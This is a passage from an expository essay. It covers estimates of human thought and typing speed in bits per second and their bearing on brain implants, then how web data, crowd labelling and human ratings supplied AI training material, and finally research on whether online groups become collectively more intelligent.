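Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, although the keys are no further apart, which suggests that the fingers don't set this limit. Zheng and Meister also looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, or 11.8 bits per second before the fast finger work began. Meister argued in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that fingers and voice "are not a tight bottleneck".

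| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris at a high rank | About 7 |
| Professional StarCraft | 10 |
| Advanced typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30 to 50 |

These figures differ by a factor of ten, but Zheng and Meister can treat them as agreeing because the gap they want to explain is much larger. The six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times what the typist uses.

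For someone considering an implant, though, a factor of three or four matters a great deal. If people can read at 28 bits per second or more, their output might have room to rise before the brain becomes the limit. Most people have extra room because they type slowly. The New York Times (2024) cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second. But they can get to 13 bits per second by talking. (That figure leaves out the spaces between words; counting them gives 16.)

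### Why speech can carry 13 bits or 39

Christophe Coupé and colleagues reached a much higher figure for speech in 2019, when they compared 17 languages and found that speakers of each convey roughly 39 bits per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Five bits is equivalent to a choice from 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits to a choice from 256. People talk faster in languages whose syllables carry less. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs almost eight syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable, and about five at 8 bits.

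The two figures differ mainly in how predictable they assume speech is to the listener. A syllable count that takes little account of context assigns several bits even to a syllable the listener could have guessed, while Shannon's estimate assigns it almost none. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper on comparing human speech with animal communication, gives 39 bits per second for speech sounds and about 13 for words. The figure for words comes from Bergey and DeDeo's *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), a study of conversation, and matches Zheng and Meister's.

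Comparing typing at 10 bits per second with speech at 39 would therefore mix two measures and make speech look four times as fast. In words per minute, ordinary narration is only a third faster than advanced typing.

### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics gives a rough estimate of the information involved. Describing the positions of 14 major joints, with ten possible positions each, takes 14 × log₂(10) ≈ 46.5 bits, so updating them ten times a second takes 465 bits per second.

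Zheng and Meister assign such signals to an "outer brain" that handles the senses and muscles, and apply their 10 bits to an "inner brain" that chooses what to do. Sauerbrei's objection is sound about the nervous system, and it would matter to someone steering a robot's whole body. But it adds little to the case for the merge, because people don't need to tell an AI how they keep their balance. Sauerbrei himself told The New York Times that for conscious tasks Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight".

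Another objection is that people absorb far more than they can report. In response, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and their brains rewired to match what they saw. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even a perfect adjustment would encode only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. This shows that a visible change in the brain can contain very little information, but one example isn't enough to establish how much people learn unconsciously.

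A harder problem is that almost every measurement in the survey depends on something a person did or could later recall, so these measurements miss thoughts that people neither act on nor remember. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, and says its size "remains an empirical question".

Zheng and Meister doubt that people's inner life is far richer than anything they can express, and call the belief that it is the "Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if they could do them all at once, but they can only do them one after another. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine many lines at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain will communicate with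 a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone. The best implant scores, 11 bits per second for a cursor and about 7 for speech, fit that prediction, but implants that read attempted movements would be expected to produce such scores anyway.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to bypass the limit. That goes further than the evidence, since Meister admits that almost nothing is known about why people can't think many thoughts in parallel. An implant might one day change whatever causes the limit, but it would have to alter how the brain works, as Bostrom argued, and a faster connection alone would not do that.

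Angle accepts most of this, although his company makes implants. He writes that our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement. He still has a good reason to want more electrodes, because an implant needs a detailed recording to extract even a slow message reliably, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate.

### How much time a faster link could save

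Even if the brain could keep up, the saving would depend on how much of a job people spend communicating, as with the engineer who types for one hour in ten. The general rule is:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)**

Here *f* is the share of total time spent entering requests, and *s* is how many times faster the new link is. With a perfect link, *f* ÷ *s* falls to zero, so if entering requests takes 10 per cent of the time, the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. The table compares a perfect link with one that is three times as fast, which is roughly what an average typist gains by dictating.

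| Share of time spent entering requests | Link three times as fast | Perfect link |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times faster | 1.11 times faster |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 100 |

A perfect link would double a person's speed only if input took half their time, and would make them ten times faster only if input took 90 per cent. Few people who write, design or program for a living spend close to that much of their day on input, because they also have to read, wait and decide what they want.

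AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could change this. If an agent does the work, the person only has to describe the task, answer the agent's questions and check the result. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, divides the hours of human work an agent saves by the hours a person spends on those three activities. He expects the time spent on questions and checking to shrink towards zero as agents remember more about their users and other software verifies the results. The person must still explain whatever is new about each task, so at that point only faster input can raise the ratio for a single task.

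Suppose the new part takes 300 words to explain. An average typist would need about six minutes, and someone dictating would need just under two. A link ten times as fast as speech would cut that to 11 seconds. If dictation were all the person had to do, they could start ten times as many tasks in a day, each of which might save hours of work. This is a much better argument for a fast link than Musk's complaint about typing with thumbs.

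It assumes, however, that the person already knows what to say. If someone thinks for eight minutes and dictates for two, a link that made dictation instant would make them only 1.25 times as fast. Loosmore's formula treats human output as limited by speaking and typing speed, but if Zheng and Meister are right, composing the request also has a speed limit. A faster link matters even less for recurring tasks, because a person has to explain them only once.

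Information coming back from the agents is a bigger problem. Suppose one agent writes 50 words a second, or 3,000 a minute, about 19 times as fast as a person dictates. Zheng and Meister's range for reading corresponds to roughly 340 to 540 words a minute, so one agent would write six to nine times as fast as a person reads. With a hundred agents, even someone reading at the top of that range would see only about one word in 560. A faster link to the same brain wouldn't help, so the reader would have to rely on summaries, usually from another AI. Loosmore thinks there is more to gain from well-designed diagrams and dashboards, which need only a screen, than from faster input.

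People and programs can play StarCraft through the same controls, but Zheng and Meister note that tournament organisers have let programs play against people only after slowing the programs to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

### Thoughts without words, and shorter delays

Supporters of the merge have a better argument than raw speed: some intentions are hard to put into words. An architect may picture a roofline but be unable to describe it after ten minutes of trying. An implant that transmitted the image would save those minutes even if the architect thought no faster. Estimates based on typing leave out this saving because a typist already has the words.

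A mental image may contain less information than the person who has it believes. People feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, but only the centre of their vision is sharp. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who paints entire cities after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have absorbed about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. But an idea can contain little information and still be hard to put into words. An implant would then be useful for translating the idea, and it would compete mainly with drawing rather than typing.

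Jiang also points out that the brain prepares many words and actions that it then drops, and that an implant with more electrodes would detect more of these. The decoder can predict which ones the user means to send, which saves time while the predictions are good, but the user must check and approve anything important. As recording improves, that approval increasingly limits how fast the user can communicate.

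A link could also reduce delays without carrying more information. Jiang lists error signals among the brain activity that implants may be able to read. If a person saw an agent about to delete the wrong folder, the implant might pause the agent before the person could reach the mouse. The signal would be a single bit, useful because it arrived half a second early. This could be important in driving or surgery. In work that takes hours, saving half a second matters only if it happens very often. Some delays would also remain with any link. People who face two tasks at once have to deal with one before they can respond to the other, so someone busy with another task would still be slow to answer an agent's question.

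Instant learning faces a different limit, which is that a skill may fit only the body that learned it. The amount of data would not be an obstacle. By Zheng and Meister's calculation, someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A typical American home connection could download that in about two minutes. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on one particular pair of hands, their muscles and years of corrected mistakes. Copying the pattern from the pianist's cortex into someone else's would work only if it also fitted the recipient's hands. Jiang expects stimulation to speed up practice without replacing it, and leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to transfer.

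### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could measure *f* for real jobs without operating on anyone, by halving the speed at which people can enter requests. A task in which input takes 10 per cent of the time would take 10 per cent longer. They could then use *f* to work out the most time that any implant could save. Loosmore proposes a related test in which the same people work with faster input, such as dictation, and separately with clearer displays. He predicts that faster input will mainly shorten planning and clearer displays will mainly shorten checking. He would consider his theory refuted if both saved time evenly across all phases.

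The decisive experiment can't be done yet, because it needs able-bodied volunteers with implants. They would do real work, such as programming or design, on some days with the implant and on others with a keyboard, a pencil and dictation. They would need equal practice with each, and the same AI would have to assist them throughout, so that good predictions by the software weren't mistaken for a good link. Judges who didn't know which method a volunteer had used would count the acceptable work finished per hour.

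The researchers could also cap the implant at 10, 20, 40 and 80 bits per second. If the volunteers' output stopped rising near the speed of speech, Zheng and Meister would be right that the bottleneck is in the brain. If it kept rising up to 80, the fast inner stream would be real, and Musk would be right that people's fingers slow their output.

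## Whether the internet became intelligent or supplied the material for AI

If Zheng and Meister are right, a person can produce only about 10 useful bits per second, however good the brain-computer interface. But the internet can collect what billions of people have typed, photographed and recommended, and keep it for decades. This collection has mattered far more as the material on which companies trained AI than as the mind that global brain theorists expected it to become.

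### Did the network wake up?

Nobody has found anything the internet does that needs consciousness to explain it. The newspaper version of Kelly's essay gave a deadline of 2015, which passed without anyone identifying a conscious network. The claim is unsupported, but it is also very hard to refute without an accepted theory of which systems are conscious.

There is better evidence against the claim that the internet acts as a single agent. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, what they may take. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal to replace this system, reports that GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, is both the AI crawler that sites most often forbid by name and the one they most often allow by name. A single person can have conflicting wishes too, but these sites have different owners who want different things.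 The closest thing to a collective decision was made by one company, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Rijo (2026) reported in August, in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, that Cloudflare had made refusing AI training the default for sites that carry advertising.

The claim that people on the internet solve problems together is loosely true. Programmers have asked about 24 million questions on the website Stack Overflow and written about 36 million answers, far more than any one of them could have produced. But each answer came from somebody who already knew it or worked it out, as on Vinge's Usenet. No group of internet users has come close to outperforming the best human minds in nearly every field, so the claim is false in the strict sense. Vinge's second route has therefore not produced a superintelligence, and nothing about the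 internet in December 2026 suggests that it soon will.

### Photographs from the web and labels from paid workers

In the late 2000s, researchers who wanted software to recognise objects had too few examples to train it on. One standard collection had 19,737 photographs of 20 kinds of object. A new collection, ImageNet, was meant to cover most English nouns. Its creators took the nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and entered them into several image search engines. To find more pictures, they repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese and Spanish.

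Search engines return many wrong pictures, so people had to check them. Slides by ImageNet (2017) give the team's first estimate of the work, for 40,000 nouns with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three checks per picture and a speed of two pictures per second:

**40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years**

That figure assumes one person working without sleep. The team considered having software do some of the labelling, but thought that a machine-labelled collection could only be as good as the best programs of the time. They turned to Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and between 2007 and 2010 some 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures. Several workers judged each picture independently, because some made mistakes or ignored the instructions. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according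 to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

The collection became the basis of an annual competition. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won it by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics chips, and most of the field soon adopted their approach.

### Text that Reddit users had recommended

A language model needs far more text than anyone could commission. The web had plenty, though much of it was very bad. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates from 2008, was the obvious source, but earlier researchers had found many of its documents unintelligible. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI selected better text for GPT-2. Sorting the web by hand would have been exceptionally expensive, so the team used the votes that people had already cast on links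 posted to the discussion site Reddit. They followed every outgoing link with a score of at least 3, about 45 million in all. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest, they had just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

Hardly anyone wrote these pages to teach a machine, but a model could still learn from them. On one page, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model predicting the last word of his remark will do better if it has learned some French. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks such as translation in this way, without anyone preparing exercises for it.

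Reddit's voters acted much like the readers in Bollen and Heylighen's experiment, since in both cases a program used people's ordinary choices to determine what was worth keeping. *The Pile* (2021), a public collection of training text, also used Reddit votes to select pages.

OpenAI published the full recipe for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The table counts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens of English make about 80 words.

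| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% |
| First collection of books | 12 billion | 8% |
| Second collection of books | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Pages that Reddit users had recommended made up less than 4 per cent of the available text, but OpenAI gave them 22 per cent of the training, nearly six times their share of the text. The model was trained on all of Wikipedia about three times, but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI had already cut that text from 45 terabytes to just over half a terabyte, mainly by keeping pages that resembled sources it trusted.

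### Code, answers and ratings

Programmers also supplied training data for AI. OpenAI trained Codex, an early programming model, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex learned faster when OpenAI started from a model already trained on English but, surprisingly, ended up no better than a model trained from scratch. The shared code was apparently enough to teach programming. InCoder, another programming model of the period, learned from a similar amount of GitHub code and 57 gigabytes of Stack Overflow content, according to *MultiPL-E* (2022).

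A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make its models answer, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to sample requests and rank the models' replies. Further training made the models more likely to give the kinds of reply the contractors preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so what counted as a good answer depended partly on who was judging.

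Developers of the leading models usually name broad kinds of data, such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by AI, but they don't publish a table of proportions like the one for GPT-3. Outsiders have had to infer the proportions, and one method uses the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build it by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the joins reveals what kind of text they used. Using this method, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that 63 per cent of the data for GPT-3.5 was code and 27 per cent was web text. These figures are only a rough guide, because a company could build its tokenizer from one mix and train the model on another, but they suggest that GPT-3's mix was out of date within a few years.

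### Is the supply running out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how long public text would last, and updated their figures in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these central figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their own estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, but the true number could be from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

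Only 10 to 40 per cent of that text is good enough to use, but developers can train on the same text several times, which has the same effect as having up to about five times as much data. These two adjustments nearly cancel out and leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest published training set in 2024 had 15 trillion, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold each year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in just under four years, so Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the supply around 2028, and almost certainly between 2026 and 2032. Private messages and closed social networks contain much more text, but adding all of it would postpone the date by only about a year and a half.

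December 2026 falls inside that window, but the leading developers keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how close they are to the limit. Websites have also begun to withhold their text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited sites in September 2025 and found that 10.6 per cent of them blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. Among news outlets with a record of accurate reporting, 55 per cent blocked it, compared with 4 per cent of the least accurate. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that nearly 40 per cent of top sites blocked AI crawlers in September 2026, though Zyte sells web-scraping tools and may have chosen its sample differently.

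Refusing to supply training material has also become less risky for site owners, who used to worry that blocking AI companies would remove their sites from search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that let owners keep their sites in search while refusing their use for AI training.

None of this has yet left the models short of text. A robots.txt file is only a request, and it doesn't affect copies that companies already have. Some newspapers that block other crawlers allow OpenAI's because the company pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a decline in the educational quality of the text in FineWeb, a widely used collection drawn from Common Crawl, and found a slight improvement. The share of text that met the standard for educational use rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent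 since.

Stack Overflow is a more worrying case, because people have almost stopped producing the material there. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, a researcher named Sharma says AI tools are "thinning the source that created them". PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports, from the site's own database, that users asked 2.18 million questions in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, which is 0.7 per cent of the monthly record set in March 2014. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can't be the whole explanation, because the decline had begun years earlier and many newcomers found the site's moderators hostile. But the decline was steepest after programmers could ask a chatbot instead.

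When someone asks a chatbot a question, the exchange still produces information, since the user may report that the first answer failed and the second worked. The company that runs the chatbot can learn from that exchange if its terms allow, but nobody else can. On Stack Overflow, every programmer and AI developer could have read it. Heylighen and Bollen had hoped that small payments would win over people who wanted to charge for what they knew. Payments are now made, but they go to site owners. Reddit has earned as much as $36 million in a quarter from licensing what its users wrote.

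### Training without new human text

One of the two main ways developers can get more training data without more human writing is to have models write it. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, so the problem is quality, not quantity. When researchers train each new model on the previous model's text, the output tends to become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. ImageNet's creators had the same worry about machine-made labels, that a model trained on them couldn't surpass the one that produced them.

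The second method avoids that limit by using problems whose answers a program can check. A model tries a programming exercise many times, the computer runs each attempt against tests, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model can become better than anyone who wrote its original training text, because its attempts are judged by test results. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, using no human games. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered such methods promising for mathematics, programming and games, but doubted whether the gains would carry over to subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Developers have since made this kind of training a standard step for their strongest models.

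Training on checkable problems has reduced AI's dependence on the web but not ended it. AlphaZero could learn chess without studying human games because the rules are short and define winning completely. A model that proves theorems or repairs software must first be able to interpret the problem, and it usually gets that ability from human text. Training on checkable problems comes afterward and builds on what the model learned from the web.

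### What AI would be like without the web

Alec Radford, first author on the GPT-2 paper, has since helped run a nearly decisive experiment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web pages from FineWeb.

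The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language and arithmetic. The model trained on older text was well behind on general knowledge, but about half of the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Some of the rest probably came from bad scans. In a separate test, a model trained on old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people, and simple corrections raised this to about 70 per cent.

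Programming was the main exception. The pre-1931 model's training data contained no computer programs, so Levine and colleagues showed it a few examples and gave it 100 attempts at each exercise. Its only correct solutions were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For its best solution, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is impressive for a model trained only on text from before the electronic computer, but its counterpart trained on web text did far better.

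The experiment didn't fully exclude the influence of later text. Some had slipped into the training data, so the model knew a little about the Second World War, and Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to train its conversational version. The model's low scores also reflect its size. In a test of knowledge about the past, reported in *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. But a web-trained model about half the size of the pre-1931 one scored 25.5, so the web can't account for most of that difference.

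Chips and algorithms account for much of the progress in modern AI. The web already had some 2 billion pages in 2000, when nobody could have trained GPT-3 on them. In 2019, Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same web pages, selected through Reddit, and tested how well each could supply the last word of a passage. The smallest was right 46 per cent of the time and the largest, about thirteen times its size, 63 per cent. Both had learned from the same people's writing, so the improvement came from computation.

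The web mattered mostly for the amount of text it supplied. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. At that rate, a company commissioning the 15 trillion tokens of the largest published training set in 2024 would have needed about 1.7 million typists for a year, all composing as fast as they typed, and no company would have paid for that. Libraries could have supplied some of the text. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and print from later decades would add much more.

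Some steps needed far fewer people. Forty contractors in a single office could have rated GPT-3's answers. A few hundred full-time clerks could have labelled ImageNet, though a university team could hardly have afforded them. Shared code is the hardest ingredient to replace, because without a network most of it would have stayed inside the companies that wrote it. With the same chips but no web, people would probably still have developed language models some years later, but those models would have been good at writing prose and poor at programming. Their poor programming would have slowed AI research too, since AI now writes much of the code it requires.

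### A library or a mind?

The political scientist Farrell, the psychologist Gopnik, the statistician Shalizi and the sociologist Evans give much more of the credit to the people who produced the data. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. Most of the detail is lost, but a baker can act on the price of flour without knowing about the harvest. A language model likewise condenses an enormous body of writing into a form that people can query and rearrange.

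On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues say the algorithms "are not really the key to the models' success", and that AI depends on libraries, the web and a great many workers. Shalizi (2025) calls such models "a new form of information retrieval". In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still consider it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

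This view explains the cover letter very well. It explains less well the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 of conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, because the systems could not have retrieved proofs that nobody had written. Farrell and colleagues did allow for some novelty. They expected models to find patterns "invisible to any particular human" by connecting distant pieces of writing, and a new proof may consist largely of old techniques in an unfamiliar combination. Human mathematicians also learn from existing writing and still get credit for their theorems.

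Training on checkable problems is a more serious difficulty for the cultural-technology view. On that view, models have no conception of truth and simply generate likely text, while intelligent agents act on the world, find out what happens and revise their beliefs. But a model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again does a narrow version of what agents do, and it gets information from the computer that no author put on the web. The view is largely right as a history of where models came from, but it has become a poor guide to what the strongest ones can do. Farrell and Shalizi may still be right about motives, because a system can prove a theorem without wanting anything.

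Even if a chatbot's answer really comes from millions of writers, that does not show that the network is thinking as a global brain, with the model combining their contributions. A trained model would go on working if all those writers logged off for good. They contributed to the answer in the way that textbook writers contribute to a student's exam, and those writers are not doing the thinking when the student solves a problem that isn't in the book.

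### Who saw this role coming?

Several global brain theorists were partly right. Heylighen and Bollen correctly predicted that web users would supply AI with common-sense facts, and Hillis that AI would depend on the network. But AI is trained in data centres that are, in effect, stand-alone supercomputers, and Hillis had not expected the first real AI to come from one.

Kelly came closest in 2005, when he wrote that people who tagged their photographs on Flickr were "teaching the Machine to give names to images". Within a few years, ImageNet's creators were collecting photographs from Flickr and other sites for almost exactly that purpose. They had to pay people to check the pictures, which Kelly had not expected, but later image models did learn from captions that people had written for their own reasons. His larger mistake was to think that the network itself would learn from the growing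 links between its pages. Instead, companies copied the pages and trained separate models on them, and those models can work without the network.

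## Whether connected groups of people become more intelligent

A network might also improve the thinking of the people using it, and Vinge wanted software for "human teams that really work". Psychologists call a group's ability to solve problems, measured as a whole, its collective intelligence. A group can do better than its average member just by letting its best member answer, so the harder test is whether it can do better than its best member.

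### Clever groups and clever members

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. The groups worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

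Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the variation. It was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions, if they shared speaking turns more equally, and if they included more women.

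The researchers then tested whether *c* predicted how well 107 of the groups did on a new architectural design task. On a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction, *c* had a weight of 0.36 and average intelligence had a weight of 0.05. *c* was clearly the better predictor, but a weight of 0.36 explains only about 13 per cent of the differences in design scores.

Two challenges followed in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and argued that the factor explained little of the performance on many tasks, and that groups making hardly any effort could produce a misleading pattern. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies, in which members' own intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Woolley and two colleagues replied to Credé and Howardson. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl,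 Woolley and others, gave a fuller answer. It pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its collective intelligence, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition.

The pooled analysis is good evidence that some groups are generally better than others, although several of its researchers were defending their own earlier work. It also gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 study did. But *c* compares groups with other groups, so a group could score very well and still do worse than its cleverest member would have alone.

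### Polymath, Foldit and Wikipedia

Large online projects come closer to what Vinge had in mind. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting anyone to help find a new proof of a theorem about unavoidable patterns on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments and found a new proof.

A later Polymath project shows more clearly that such a group is good at improving other people's ideas. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Polymath volunteers cut that figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, working separately, then reached 600 by a different method, and the volunteers used his idea to get down to 246. Individuals made the two breakthroughs, but the group improved on them faster than any member could have alone.

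In Foldit, a computer game from the University of Washington, players try to fold proteins into their natural shapes. In 2011 they took three weeks to model an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for biologists to work out its structure, which the biologists had failed to do for more than a decade. Players passed unfinished models to teammates, who noticed improvements the original player had missed. But each puzzle needed weeks of human attention. Since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, more than any number of players could model in that time.

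The English Wikipedia has grown to over 7 million articles, more than any one person could write or even read. But its rules forbid original research, so it collects what people already know rather than making new discoveries. The number of regular editors peaked in 2007 and fell by more than a third over the next several years. Researchers partly blamed the rules and automatic filters that volunteers had introduced to control vandalism, because these also drove away newcomers.

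### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

In the mathematician Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project, launched in September 2024, volunteers worked with software that checks proofs. They studied simple laws about combining two things to get a third, such as x ◊ y = y ◊ x, where ◊ stands for any way of combining two things. Some laws imply others. For example, if every combination gives the same result, then the order can't matter. The reverse is false, since order doesn't matter in addition but different pairs of numbers can have different sums.

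The volunteers took the 4,694 laws that use ◊ at most four times and asked whether each one implies each of the others, which made 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that more than fifty contributors had answered them all by April 2025.

Contributors claimed tasks on a shared website, which prevented two people from claiming the same one. They submitted proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because implications form chains, the group had to prove only about 600,000 results directly, and programs worked out the rest. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed rules, handled most of the easy cases. About two dozen cases each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

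Language models contributed little. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rules that settled every question about one law, but on most of the hard cases the models suggested nothing that people hadn't already thought of. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, and AI systems have since proved far harder theorems. A small neural network trained on about 1 per cent of the answers predicted the others with 99.3 per cent accuracy, but it still got about 150,000 wrong, and its predictions weren't proofs.

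This is the best case for Vinge's claim about teams. No contributor or program could cover the whole problem, many of the informal proofs contained errors, and one useful theory came from a latecomer who knew something the founders didn't. But the organisers had chosen a problem that suited a crowd, because it split into small pieces, needed little advanced mathematics, and allowed people to measure partial progress. Even so, one question about finite systems and its mirror image remained open despite extensive efforts. The 57,882 laws that use ◊ exactly five times would make about 3.35 billion new questions, and the group made only partial progress on a much narrower question about those laws.

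### Why groups stop growing

Each new member has to coordinate with the others. Five people form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Bolan and colleagues explain that small teams of mathematicians rely on mutual trust and on checking one another's work, and that Polymath needed human moderators to review and combine contributions. Neither method would work for 22 million statements. Lean, a program that checks proofs, let contributors use proofs from strangers without having to trust them. Few other fields have such a program. For example, no program can check whether a plan for reforming the health service is correct.

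People also read slowly. If each of 50 members writes 500 words a day, the group produces 25,000 words a day, which take about an hour to read at the speeds in Zheng and Meister's survey. With 500 members, the reading would take 8 to 12 hours a day. A group can grow beyond that only if most members ignore most of what the others write, as they do on Wikipedia. This works well for an encyclopedia, but it makes the group less like a single mind.

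A different problem arises when members copy one another. Averaging many guesses works because individual errors cancel out, which requires people to make different errors. For guesses of equal quality, the benefit is:

**effective number of independent members = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here *n* is the number of members and *r* is the correlation between any two members' errors. If *r* is zero, a thousand people count as a thousand independent people. If it is 0.2, they count as about five, and adding another thousand makes almost no difference. *r* rises when people see each other's answers before giving their own, or when they all consult the same website. A network can therefore make the group's average less accurate even while it makes every member better informed. Correlated errors matter less for proofs, where one correct answer is enough if the group can recognise it.

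### Three brains and a falling block

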